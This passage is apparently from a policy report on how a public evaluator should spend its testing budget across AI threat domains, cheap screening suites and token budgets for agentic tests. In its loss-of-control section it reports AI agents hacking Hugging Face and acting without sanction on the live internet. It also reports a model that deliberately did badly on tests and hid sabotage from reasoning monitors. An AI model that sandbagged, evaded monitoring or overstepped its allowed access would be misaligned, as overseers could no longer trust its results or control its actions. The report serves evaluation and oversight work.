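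It also matters whether the harm can be undone. The government can learn from the first incident of a reversible harm and respond, but only testing before release is useful against an irreversible one.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Within this domain, biology usually comes first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and classified knowledge, and OpenAI says it can't fully study them outside a classified setting, though a government evaluator may be able to study them in one.

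Models are close to the most worrying threshold, which is the ability to help make novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

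Anthropic concluded that the later Mythos 5.1, too, could not replace the very specialized expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, pointed out that this finding depended heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for novel weapons that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

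Evaluators can't directly test a model's ability to help make a weapon, because nobody should ask it to help make a real one. They have to use harmless substitutes, the most informative of which are slow trials with human volunteers. But the harm from such a weapon could be irreversible, since a pathogen can keep spreading after its release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, also cites the difficulty of building defenses against some of these weapons.

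This makes novel biological weapons the best candidate for new tests of ability. The possible harm is extreme, the developer itself finds the model's ability difficult to judge, and a good test could change that judgment. But once a developer already assumes that its model can help with known weapons, another test of that ability is unlikely to change anything, and the evaluator should test the safeguards instead.

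### Cyberattack

In cyber, the best models have already passed a very high threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level. OpenAI assigns this level to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

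Evidence of harm also comes from outside the laboratory. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such counts depend on investigators noticing that an attacker used AI, so better detection could explain part of the rise. Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that forced services offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

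Cyber harm is easier to reverse than a pandemic. Engineers can patch software and restore systems from backups, but they can't make a stolen secret private again, and people may die if a hospital loses its computers. Google argues that automated defense and social adaptation would limit the damage if someone stole a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

Cyber is also the easiest domain to test directly, because a model can attack a simulated network that works much like a real one. But finding out whether the leading models are dangerous no longer justifies most of a cyber budget, because OpenAI has already answered that question for Astra. An evaluator can learn more by testing whether the safeguards hold and estimating how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download, will have the same abilities.

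The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the shorter gap also applies to Astra, open-weight models will match it between January and April 2027. Users can train refusals out of a downloaded model, so even excellent safeguards on Astra may give defenders only a few months. They could estimate how long they have by tracking the gap.

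### Loss of control and automated AI research

A year ago, most evidence about loss of control came from artificial experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI models acting without human direction hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) then had an incident in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28. AISI had run one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

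These runs show that testing can itself cause harm, so part of any budget for this domain has to pay for secure test systems. They don't measure how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters.

OpenAI and Anthropic both took the summer's events seriously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on August 18. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty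 after the incident disclosures.

A reassuring test result may mean very little. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. When OpenAI pushed its Astra model to evade this monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks under ordinary conditions, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

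Automated AI research is a separate danger, although most frameworks put it near loss of control. A model that speeds up research could lead to models reaching every other threshold sooner. Anthropic's threshold is twice the 2018 to 2024 rate of AI progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this meant progress in AI abilities overall, not researchers' productivity. Two months earlier, the company had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold it used at the time, but admitted that ruling out a model having crossed it was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

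An outside evaluator can give a model research tasks, but AI companies hold the best evidence of how close models are to automating research. Google says it may use information about how much AI is speeding up its own research, as well as formal tests. OpenAI has published some information of this kind. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down. A government may learn more by requiring companies to report this information than by building another test.

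In a letter Burnham quoted to the committee, AISI said that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". AISI believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it said this was highly uncertain. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

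This domain has the most severe worst case, but today's tests may settle less about it than about any other domain. An early incident may be easy to contain, as AISI's was, but a more capable system that copied itself or resisted shutdown might not be. The domain needs a guaranteed minimum share of the budget, and for now much of that money should go to studying incidents and finding out whether models can fool the tests.

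### Large-scale manipulation

AISI's persuasion research has shown that chatbots can change people's political opinions. Researchers can test this quite directly by asking volunteers for their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google had also developed manipulation tests that use human participants.

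Estimating harm from these studies is much harder. A volunteer who changes their mind after a ten-minute chat may change it back a week later, or might have ignored the same chatbot at home. An influence campaign also needs accounts, money and an audience, and evaluators learn little about those from testing the model.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before release. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, and expects the harm to develop more slowly than in other domains and to leave room for social defenses. Google's expectation is probably right for propaganda in general, but it is less reassuring just before an election, because a country can't easily rerun one. An evaluator could reasonably spend little on manipulation tests before each release, pay for an occasional large study, and ask companies for data on the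 campaigns they detect.

### What companies and governments put on their lists

The published lists of domains overlap a lot. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own safety policy, separate from the document it wrote to meet its legal duties. Developers can choose to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six domains.

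| Document | Weapons | Cyber | Loss of control and AI research | Manipulation | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own safety policy | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | No | Research categories for emerging risks |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Loss of control, including self-improvement | Yes, mainly through monitoring | None named |
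| Anthropic, safety policy | Chemical and biological | Tests reported in system cards | AI research and sabotage | No threshold | None named |
| Google, safety framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | AI research, stealth and awareness of surroundings | Yes, exploratory | None named |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Loss of control | Yes | Developers must look for further systemic risks |
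| AI Security Institute, research agenda | "Dual-use science" | Yes | Autonomous systems | Human influence | Crime and effects on society |

Some of the agreement comes from copying. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. These frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. So six documents that all name biological weapons are weaker evidence than six independent studies would be.

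OpenAI's two lists differ largely because of the law. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instant or impossible to remedy. Manipulation is hard to measure and usually slow, so it does not meet these criteria. But the EU code names it, so it appears in the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the code.

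These criteria are reasonable for a company deciding when to add safeguards. A public evaluator should be more careful about requiring that a risk be measurable. If it tests only what it can already measure, it may never improve the tests for loss of control, which are currently weak.

Companies also rank domains by what they can control. Google recommends the strongest protection against theft for models that could fully automate its AI research, and less for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model from Google, so stronger security would do less to stop them. The lower level of protection doesn't mean Google thinks a pandemic would be less harmful.

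AISI has a wider list because a government is responsible for more than a company's products. It chooses risks that advanced AI makes much worse, that a government research body is well placed to address, and that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It therefore also studies fraud and other crime, overreliance on AI, and unstable markets caused by many AI agents interacting. It is exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material.

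### Harms that are already happening

Many critics think even this wider list gives too much weight to catastrophe. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical future dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and filling the internet with synthetic media.

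The case for testing present harms first is strongest when there is plenty of evidence for them and little for the competing catastrophic scenario. Fraud already harms people, and money spent on an unlikely disaster can't also be spent on protecting them. Some frameworks define risk in ways that make neglect of present harms more likely. OpenAI's legal framework counts risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. A million separate $1,000 frauds would also cost $1 billion, but none would come close to that threshold.

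The usual reply is that other bodies already deal with present harms. Police forces and banks can count frauds without testing a model and adjust their response as the numbers change, but nobody can wait for statistics on engineered pandemics before acting. This is a good argument for spending more on catastrophic risks than their share of today's harm would suggest.

Present harms should still get some of the budget. AISI can test an unreleased model at low cost to find out whether it will help a fraudster, which a bank can't do by counting frauds. Working with other parts of government, AISI wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. It expanded the set by rewording the requests, ran them on a variety of models, and used another model to mark whether each answer was a refusal or gave substantial help. The early version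 covered only text, gave the model one chance to answer, and measured whether the model complied, not whether a criminal would benefit. But developers can use the results to improve refusals before release, so a small budget can prevent some harm.

Spending some of the budget on tests for crimes that happen every day is also one of the few ways an evaluator can learn whether its tests predict real harm. If a cyber test ranks one model as far more dangerous than another, investigators should eventually find attackers using that model more, once they allow for its price and safeguards. No evaluator will get this kind of feedback on pandemic risk before a pandemic happens.

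## What can a cheap screening suite rule out?

Once an evaluator has chosen its threat domains, it has to decide which models should get expensive tests. A screening suite can clear models that are probably too weak to be dangerous, which leaves staff more time for the others. It is much less useful for proving that a model is dangerous.

### What a suite costs to build, run and renew

AISI does most of the work before the first model arrives. It prepares questions and rubrics, and checks its automatic markers against scores from human experts. It also regularly runs its suites on publicly available models, because it needs older scores to interpret new ones.

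The Institute for Progress puts the cost of a technical employee at $350,000 (about £260,000) a year, so four people working for a year would cost a little over £1m. That comes to about £13,000 per model if the suite lasts two years and the evaluator tests 40 models a year, or about £52,000 if the suite lasts only six months. An evaluator can save some of this by borrowing benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), the US center has access to private benchmarks through agreements with METR, RAND, SecureBio and other organizations.

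Running a suite is usually much cheaper than building one. The best-known early figures are for HELM, a broad collection of tests that Stanford University released in 2022. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running HELM on one model cost between $85 and $10,926 when Stanford paid a company for access. Open models each took 540 to 4,200 hours of processor time. Testing 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total.

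A suite for one threat domain can be far smaller. If it has 1,000 questions and each answer takes 2,000 tokens, the answers would cost $150 at $75 per million output tokens, the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Trying ten combinations of prompts and settings would raise that to $1,500. One employee costs more than four times as much per week, so most of the cost of a screening run is staff time spent choosing prompts, checking the marking and writing the report.

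Renewing the suite is harder to budget for, because the evaluator doesn't know how soon the questions will become too easy for models or end up in their training data. Each time it replaces part of the suite, it also has to retest older models on the updated version to compare their scores with those of newer models.

### Cutting thousands of questions to a hundred

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that they could often cut the computing needed to rank models on the HELM benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same order. Their method first tests a new model on a small sample of questions. If the model clearly belongs near the bottom, testing stops. Otherwise the model gets a larger sample, and only the likely leaders get the full test.

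The savings came from asking fewer questions on each topic. Dropping whole topics made the ranking much less reliable. An evaluator that wants a shorter suite should therefore cover every step in the path to harm, with fewer questions on each.

A more elaborate way to shorten a test is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In a common version,

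chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The simplest version sets a to 1 for every question. A model with an ability of 1 then has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1, a 95% chance at difficulty −2, and a 5% chance at difficulty 4.

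A question's information about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a given a, the information is highest when P is 50%. At 95%, it is less than a fifth as much, because the evaluator already knows roughly what will happen. Adaptive tests use this formula to choose each question based on the model's earlier answers.

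In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used item response theory to cut MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100. They took public results for 395 models and used three-quarters of the models to estimate the properties of each question. They then sorted similar questions into 100 groups and kept the most typical question from each. They estimated a new model's ability from its answers to these 100 and used that estimate to predict its answers to the rest. The estimated score differed from the true score by about two percentage points on average, and almost never by more than four.

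### What later work has found

Short tests are less reliable when models have similar scores. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often a short test ranked two models in the same order as the full test. With ten questions, no method of choosing them matched the full test's order at least 80% of the time for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Separating similar models often took 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well as a carefully selected one.

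A bigger problem for a public evaluator is that each important new model is likely to be stronger than the models used to design the test. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) simulated this by using weaker models' results to choose the questions, then testing only the strongest 30% of models. Choosing questions at random beat every other method except one, which it roughly matched. It did significantly worse when the new models resembled the old ones. Careful selection can therefore still help with routine releases, but an evaluator most needs a reliable score when a model is unlike its predecessors.

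Careful selection also requires results from earlier models, which a new or secret suite won't have. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes this point about adaptive tests, which usually need questions of known difficulty. The cheaper method in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which looks for an especially good random subset, worked best when there were results from only a few earlier models, and stayed close to the strongest alternatives when there were thousands. Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) and concluded that no single compression ratio is safe for every benchmark.

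For a small evaluator, several hundred questions chosen at random within each topic are probably good enough. A more sophisticated way of choosing them would save little when 1,000 answers cost $150. Using fewer questions saves more when people have to mark the answers. If an expert takes ten minutes per answer, marking 1,000 takes 167 hours and marking 100 takes 17. The savings would be most valuable for agentic tests, but according to Hugging Face those can be cut only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, for reasons the next section explains.

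### Why a good ranking can miss a dangerous model

Most of this research is about whether a short test ranks models in the same order as a long one, but an evaluator needs to notice the one model that has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried item response theory on six safety benchmarks. One was the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. An adaptive test with 78 of its 1,273 questions produced a ranking of ten new models that had a correlation of 0.90 with the full test's ranking, where 1 means the same order. With 78 questions chosen at random, the correlation was 0.86.

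A short test can make serious mistakes even with a correlation of 0.90. Suppose it ranks the most capable of ten models fourth and keeps the others in order. The correlation is still 0.93, but an evaluator that could afford deep tests for only the top three models would miss the most capable one.

Rankings also don't show how close any model is to a threshold. If every model gained 20 points, the order would stay the same, even if half of them had become dangerous. A threshold set using the full suite may also not work for a shorter one. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that one common way of selecting questions raised models' MMLU scores by about eight points on average. A 60% threshold would then flag a typical model whose true score was 52%.

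Compressing a test suite can even remove its most useful questions. Before choosing their short tests, Spagliardi and colleagues dropped questions on which almost all models had the same result. This makes sense for ranking models, since those questions do little to distinguish them. But if no existing model can do a dangerous task, passing a test of that task may be the first sign that a new model can. An evaluator should keep some very hard questions in the suite, even if every model has failed them so far.

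### When does a low score rule out danger?

A low score can rule out a particular danger only if the suite covers a step that an attacker can't do without the model. Suppose novices can't complete a harmful laboratory project unless somebody helps them work out why a procedure failed. If a model can't give even basic help with this, it can't get them through the project by itself. But if they could ask a knowledgeable friend about the failure, the model's help with another step might still lead to serious harm. The evaluator needs to write down which step the suite covers and why an attacker would need a model for it.

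The testers must also have elicited the model's full ability. AISI says its quickest automated tests give low confidence that testers have seen the most a model can do, and that nobody has established how well cheap tests can replace expensive ones. A low score after an afternoon of simple prompting therefore rules out very little. Conversely, testers will overestimate the model if they improve their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, so AISI keeps separate questions for each purpose.

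A model that fails 100 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters more in cyber, where attackers can often try again and can see when an attempt has worked, than when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

A high score rarely proves that a model is dangerous. The model may know how to fix a failed procedure but be unable to guide a beginner through it, or it may know only what a search engine would have found. A harmful project also has other steps, some of which need equipment, money or practical skill. Evaluators therefore usually respond to a high score with a deeper test, unless they have already shown that models with similar scores give people real help.

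The reverse is true when the suite tests safeguards. It can prove that they can fail with one harmful answer, but even 1,000 refusals don't guarantee that they will hold against a new method of attack.

### Saturated, leaked and deliberately failed tests

A test is saturated when most models score close to the maximum. In the formula above, P × (1 − P) is then nearly zero, so another easy question adds almost nothing. A saturated test of ability can still clear a small, weak model, but none of the leading ones. AISI tries to delay saturation by writing tasks too hard for current models and giving partial credit for completed steps, which also shows how quickly models are improving.

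Tests of refusals saturate as well. On one benchmark that Spagliardi and colleagues studied, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, so the seemingly small gap between scores of 95.7% and 99.9% is the difference between 43 unsafe responses and one. Near the ceiling, counting and reading the failures is more informative than comparing percentages.

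Questions can also leak into training data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately overfitted small, old-fashioned models to public tests. These models scored 84% to 89% on a set of medical exam questions, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 86%. Leaked questions about dangerous knowledge usually cause false alarms, because a model can recite the answer without being able to use it. Leaked refusal tests are worse, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse exactly those requests, which could lead the evaluator to clear a model with weak safeguards. Keeping questions secret helps, but every test run sends them to the developer's computers, so AISI wants guarantees that developers won't log them.

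The hardest problem is a model that deliberately does badly on tests, as Astra could in the OpenAI experiment described in section 3. Adding more questions doesn't solve this, because the model can hide its ability on those too. If a suite would normally catch 95% of dangerous models but one in five of them hides its ability, the suite catches only 76%. Extra training on similar tasks sometimes brings out hidden ability, but the evaluator needs special access to do it. Without that access, the evaluator should be reluctant to clear a leading model based on a low score, especially if the model does much better on ordinary tasks of similar difficulty.

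### Screening 40 models

To see what screening can save, suppose developers release 40 models a year, two of which are dangerous. A deep test always finds the danger but costs £500,000, so deep-testing every model would cost £20m.

The evaluator could instead screen every model for £20,000 each, or £0.8m in total, and deep-test only the ones the suite flags. With 95% sensitivity, the suite flags 1.9 of the two dangerous models on average. With 80% specificity, it also flags 7.6 of the 38 harmless ones. The evaluator therefore deep-tests an average of 9.5 models, for £4.75m.

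| Approach | Models deep-tested | Total cost per year | Dangerous models missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-test every model | 40 | £20m | 0 |
| Screen with 95% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 9.5 | £5.55m | 0.1 |
| Screen with 70% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 9.0 | £5.3m | 0.6 |
| Screen with 98% sensitivity, 60% specificity | 17.2 | £9.38m | 0.04 |

Only one in five models flagged by the first suite is dangerous, so a flag is only a reason to investigate. Among the models it clears, about one in 300 is dangerous. With 70% sensitivity, the share of cleared models that are dangerous rises to about one in 50.

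The suite with 70% sensitivity is slightly cheaper, by £250,000 a year, but only because it misses dangerous models that would have needed a deep test. It misses one more of these every two years than the more sensitive suite does, so an evaluator that judged the suites by cost alone would choose the worse one.

Deep-testing every model can be better than screening, even when the screening works well. Compared with that, the first suite each year saves £14.45m but misses an average of 0.1 dangerous models. In section 2's worked example, leaving a dangerous model without safeguards added £380m to the expected loss. At that rate, the misses add £38m a year, far more than the suite saves. The evaluator should deep-test all 40 models if it has the money and staff. But that would cost £20m, nearly a third of AISI's annual funding and more than twice the US center's appropriation, so most evaluators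 have to screen.

An evaluator can at least choose a cautious pass mark. The last row of the table shows what might happen if the evaluator lowered the score that triggers a deep test. It would spend another £3.83m a year to catch 0.06 more dangerous models, or about £64m for each extra one. That is still worth paying if a miss costs £380m.

The evaluator also needs a reserve, because 9.5 is only an average. In about one year in five, the first suite would flag at least 12 models, and the total cost would be £6.8m or more. If the £20,000 doesn't include building the suite, a £1m suite that lasts two years adds £0.5m a year.

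The weakest assumption is that the evaluator knows the suite's sensitivity. To be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least 95%, the evaluator would have to run the suite on 59 dangerous models and have it flag all of them. At two dangerous models a year, that would take about 30 years. If the suite flagged ten out of ten, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%. No evaluator will have enough cases to distinguish the good suite in the table from one only slightly better than the 70% suite.

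Deep-testing two randomly chosen cleared models each year would find a missed danger about once in 150 years. The evaluator would learn more by running the suite on older models that deep tests have already found dangerous, and by deep-testing the cleared models that came closest to the pass mark.

### What makes a company run fuller tests?

AI companies also have to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new round of tests. They have used growth in computing, elapsed time and warning scores as triggers.

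The first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from May 2024, used the first two. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training compute that also accounts for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to leave a safety buffer between rounds by using early-warning tests that a model would pass before it reached a dangerous level.

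Later versions rely more on judgments about ability. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the September 2025 version, the first external deployment of a new frontier model or a meaningful jump in a model's capabilities triggers a risk assessment. Early-warning tests have alert thresholds below each critical level. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, organizes its assessments around Risk Reports, with rules on their scope, timing and outside review.

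A public evaluator can't simply copy these triggers, because developers know how much computing they have used, while outsiders often have to guess. AISI has used training computing as a rough guide to which models will match or surpass the best existing ones, and admits that this could miss other risky systems. A model can also become more dangerous after its release, when its developer connects it to web search or lets customers fine-tune it, or when outsiders build better software for running it as an agent. AISI has suggested testing again after changes like these.

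An evaluator that uses score gains to trigger deeper tests should compare each new model with the last one it deep-tested. AISI's second tier of testing begins when a model appears to have made a relevant advance over the previous best. If that meant a gain of at least five points, five releases in a row could each gain four points without triggering a deeper test, even though the last would be 20 points ahead of where the series began. The evaluator should also set a maximum time between deep tests of each developer's best model, in case the suite has stopped measuring what matters.

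## How much computing does an agentic test need?

In an agentic test, a model can keep trying different approaches for hours, so testers usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) it may process in one attempt. This limit is called a token budget.

A dangerous model may fail a task only because its token budget was too small. But if the token budget is too large, the evaluator pays for hours of fruitless work and can afford to run fewer tasks.

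### How success grows with the budget

Until late 2025, a bigger token budget rarely changed the result of a cyber test, because models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that the newest models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, each ran some of their private cyber tasks with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

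AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate = a + b × log₂(token budget),

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 180 million tokens to reach 40%.

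For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks.

These long attempts were still fairly cheap. At the 50-million-token cap, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Even $60 is only $1.20 per million tokens, probably because most of the tokens were repeats. An agent typically resends its whole history to the model at each step, and developers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed.

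Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the model's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Storing input costs 25% more than the standard input price, and rereading it costs 90% less. An attempt that uses 48 million reread tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost about $110 with the discount and $540 without it, so testers should check that their software uses the discount before a large run.

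### Why small budgets hide the longest tasks

An agent needs more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit. For each task, AISI counted the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. With a fixed token budget, agents therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first.

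The token cap has a large effect on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability (AISI uses 80%). Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. For the best current models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases AISI's estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

Newer models also gain more from a bigger token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A small token budget can therefore make an evaluator underestimate how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are.

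The 14-hour estimate is rough because it is longer than any task in the suite used in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The longest task there takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap to track progress because it needs to compare new models with old ones under the same conditions. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. An evaluator can reasonably use a small, fixed cap to follow trends and a large one to judge danger, as long as it tells officials which cap it used for each score.

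### What a small budget does to sensitivity

Suppose only a dangerous model can complete a certain task. The evaluator makes ten attempts and flags the model if any of them succeeds. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance per attempt with 2 million tokens, the test's sensitivity is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If 50 million tokens raise the chance of success per attempt to 30%, the test's sensitivity over ten attempts rises to 97%. In section 2's worked example, the test had no value unless its sensitivity exceeded about 57%, so that government would gain nothing from running it with the small budget. Ten attempts with the large budget would cost about $100 at AISI's average price.

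### Where extra computing does not help

Other kinds of task respond very differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cyber. The models could submit many answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts, they learned how well each answer had scored, and in the other half they learned only that the system had saved it. The researchers made five attempts per task under each condition and compared the results with what the models had achieved within the usual budget:

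| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
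| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks show small gains because their usual budgets are already large. Extra tokens help much more below those budgets. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems.

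On HealthBench, increasing the token budget to more than 600 times the usual amount made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program to see whether it works, but it can't easily find out whether its medical advice was right. But McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple agent design, and a better one might benefit more from the extra tokens.

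Agents can also use up a large token budget on the wrong approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents that trained other models, a task close to the automated AI research that evaluators worry about. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agents made about 90% of their progress in the first half of the budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents kept refining their original strategy when they needed a new one. Better prompts or tools might therefore improve such a test more than a bigger budget would.

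*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found that performance plateaued when ten leading models worked for longer on a broad mix of tasks. An evaluator should set a separate computing budget for each threat domain instead of applying AISI's cyber budget to all of them. It can run a few tasks from each domain with a very large budget, see where the gains stop, and set the budget for that domain's other tasks accordingly.

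### One long attempt or many short ones?

An evaluator could use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or on 25 short attempts of 2 million each. With the success rates in the sensitivity example, the long attempt has a 30% chance of success, while the short ones have a 72% chance of at least one success, so the short attempts look like a much better use of the tokens.

That calculation assumes every short attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. If the model can always solve one task in 20 and never the other 19, repeating the short attempts won't raise its score above 5%. A short attempt also can't complete a task that needs more tokens than the cap allows. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack described in section 1, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a thousand attempts capped at 2 million tokens each would probably all have failed.

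McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it added less than three points, and only when the total budget was close to the largest one tested. Some of the newest models did slightly worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split.

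Even a strong agent eventually gains more from a fresh attempt than from a longer session. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Longer sessions kept improving the results, and at smaller budgets some systems gained more from them than they would have from fresh attempts. At the largest budgets, every system would have gained more from spending extra tokens on fresh attempts, averaged across the benchmarks.

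Evaluators should give each attempt enough tokens to finish the task before paying for more attempts. They also have to decide what feedback the model gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers raised the score by 25 points when the model was told whether each one was correct, and by 9 points when it wasn't. Evaluators can fairly give this feedback in a hacking task, because a real attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

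### Cost per success

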